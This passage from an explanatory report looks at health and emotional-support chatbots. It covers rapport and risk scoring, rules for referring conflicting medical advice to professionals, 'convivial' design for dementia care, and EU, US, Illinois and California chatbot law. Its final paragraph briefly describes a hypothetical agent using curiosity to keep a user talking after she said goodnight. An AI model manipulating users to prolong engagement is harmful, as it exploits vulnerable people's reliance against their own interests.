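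On a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbots scored between 0.75 and 1 for rapport and boundaries, but between 0.67 and 0.75 for monitoring and responding to risk. Each score is a simple average, so failing to track symptoms counts as much as failing to direct a suicidal user to help. Because rapport and boundaries share one score, a warm chatbot can score fairly well while breaking one of the limits. The checklist does not measure reliance. In principle, limiting a chatbot's role should make people less likely to rely on it for care it cannot provide, while leaving them free to use its exercises. But people who would have benefited from more guidance may get less.

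### Referring people back to people

A health chatbot with a limited role needs a rule for when to refer a decision to a professional. *Ethical challenges in argumentation and dialogue in a healthcare context*, a paper from a European project on virtual health coaches, proposes one based on the kind of conflict. The system can settle simple conflicts itself, for example by cancelling a run for someone with a broken leg. Users can choose between harmless options, such as going for a swim or cooking a healthy dinner. But if two pieces of medical advice conflict, the system should refer the matter to a professional, because either choice could do serious harm.

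Under this rule, if Elena's doctor told her to keep taking her tablets and a pharmacist told her to stop, the agent would help her contact one of them and explain the disagreement, rather than pick a side. Referral reduces reliance on the agent's medical judgement, good or bad. Elena loses little if a doctor answers quickly, but someone who came to the chatbot because she could not afford a doctor may be left with no advice. Referral can also support good advice, as it may have done in the Chinese vaccine trial.

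Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, want designers to consider an agent's effect on relationships between people as well as on each user. They borrow the word "convivial" from the social critic Ivan Illich, who wanted tools that help people live together without losing their independence. Their main example is dementia care. One existing model needs a case officer for every 40 patients, which would mean 25,000 officers in the UK, so they accept that agents may have to do some of the work. But a nurse who visits someone at home may also share meals and personal stories with them. A health service that counts only the number of contacts would not notice if an agent displaced those meals and stories.

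As an example of a better approach, they describe mindfulness exercises on a voice assistant that people with early dementia do with their carers. They recommend that designers study families and groups as well as individuals, assess how automation changes relationships, and involve patients and carers throughout. They also want designers to consider whether more human workers would be a better solution, as community health workers have been in India and Brazil.

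For Elena, such an agent might suggest that she ask her sister to join her walks, and its developers might measure whether the sisters saw each other more. Calvo and Peters argue for this approach but do not test how it affects reliance. Seeing other people more could help Elena notice the agent's mistakes, but a friend who believes in garlic remedies could also talk her out of its good advice.

### What the law covers

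Several laws now apply to chatbots that give health advice or emotional support, but few of them deal with rapport.

| Rule | Does it cover general chatbots? | Does it address rapport itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Only where it is part of harmful manipulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No, but users must know that they are talking to AI |
| US medical device law | Only if intended for a medical purpose | No |
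| Illinois therapy law | Only if someone offers them as therapy | Yes, within therapy |
| California companion chatbot law | Yes, if they can sustain a relationship | Partly |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. The ban therefore covers harmful reliance and should not affect a friendly, honest agent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, amended the Act but left this ban in place. It also added two other prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

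Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. This prevents one kind of deception but may have little effect on either kind of reliance, since similar reminders did not stop older users from warming to Laura.

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle. An app that claims to treat depression can fall under medical device law, while a walking coach can fall outside it. A general chatbot can also fall outside it if its maker does not offer it for medical purposes, even if millions of people use it to interpret their symptoms. Where the law applies, its evidence requirements can keep ineffective products off the market, but they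 can also delay useful ones.

Illinois has gone furthest in restricting the relationship between chatbots and users. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025) became law on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or take part in "therapeutic communication" with clients. The law defines that term to include offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

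The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so it may not apply to a general chatbot that comforts people, though it does apply to a purpose-built therapy chatbot. It also blocks helpful reliance as well as harmful reliance, since a company could not offer a chatbot like Therabot to the Illinois public as therapy, despite the promising results of Therabot's trial. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for research.

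The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots. It covers systems that respond like a person and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not customer service bots, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*. CalMatters (2025) names ChatGPT as one chatbot the law covers. The law would probably cover Elena's agent too.

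California's companion chatbot law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). People can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The suicide procedure should reduce dangerous reliance in a crisis without affecting ordinary advice, but the reminders interrupt helpful conversations as well as harmful ones.

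According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and attempts to get people to use a chatbot more. The Future of Privacy Forum's outline of the final law mentions no such restriction. A rule like that might have stopped Elena's agent from using curiosity to keep her talking after she had said goodnight, but if it were too broad, it might also have stopped the agent from reminding her to log her blood pressure.
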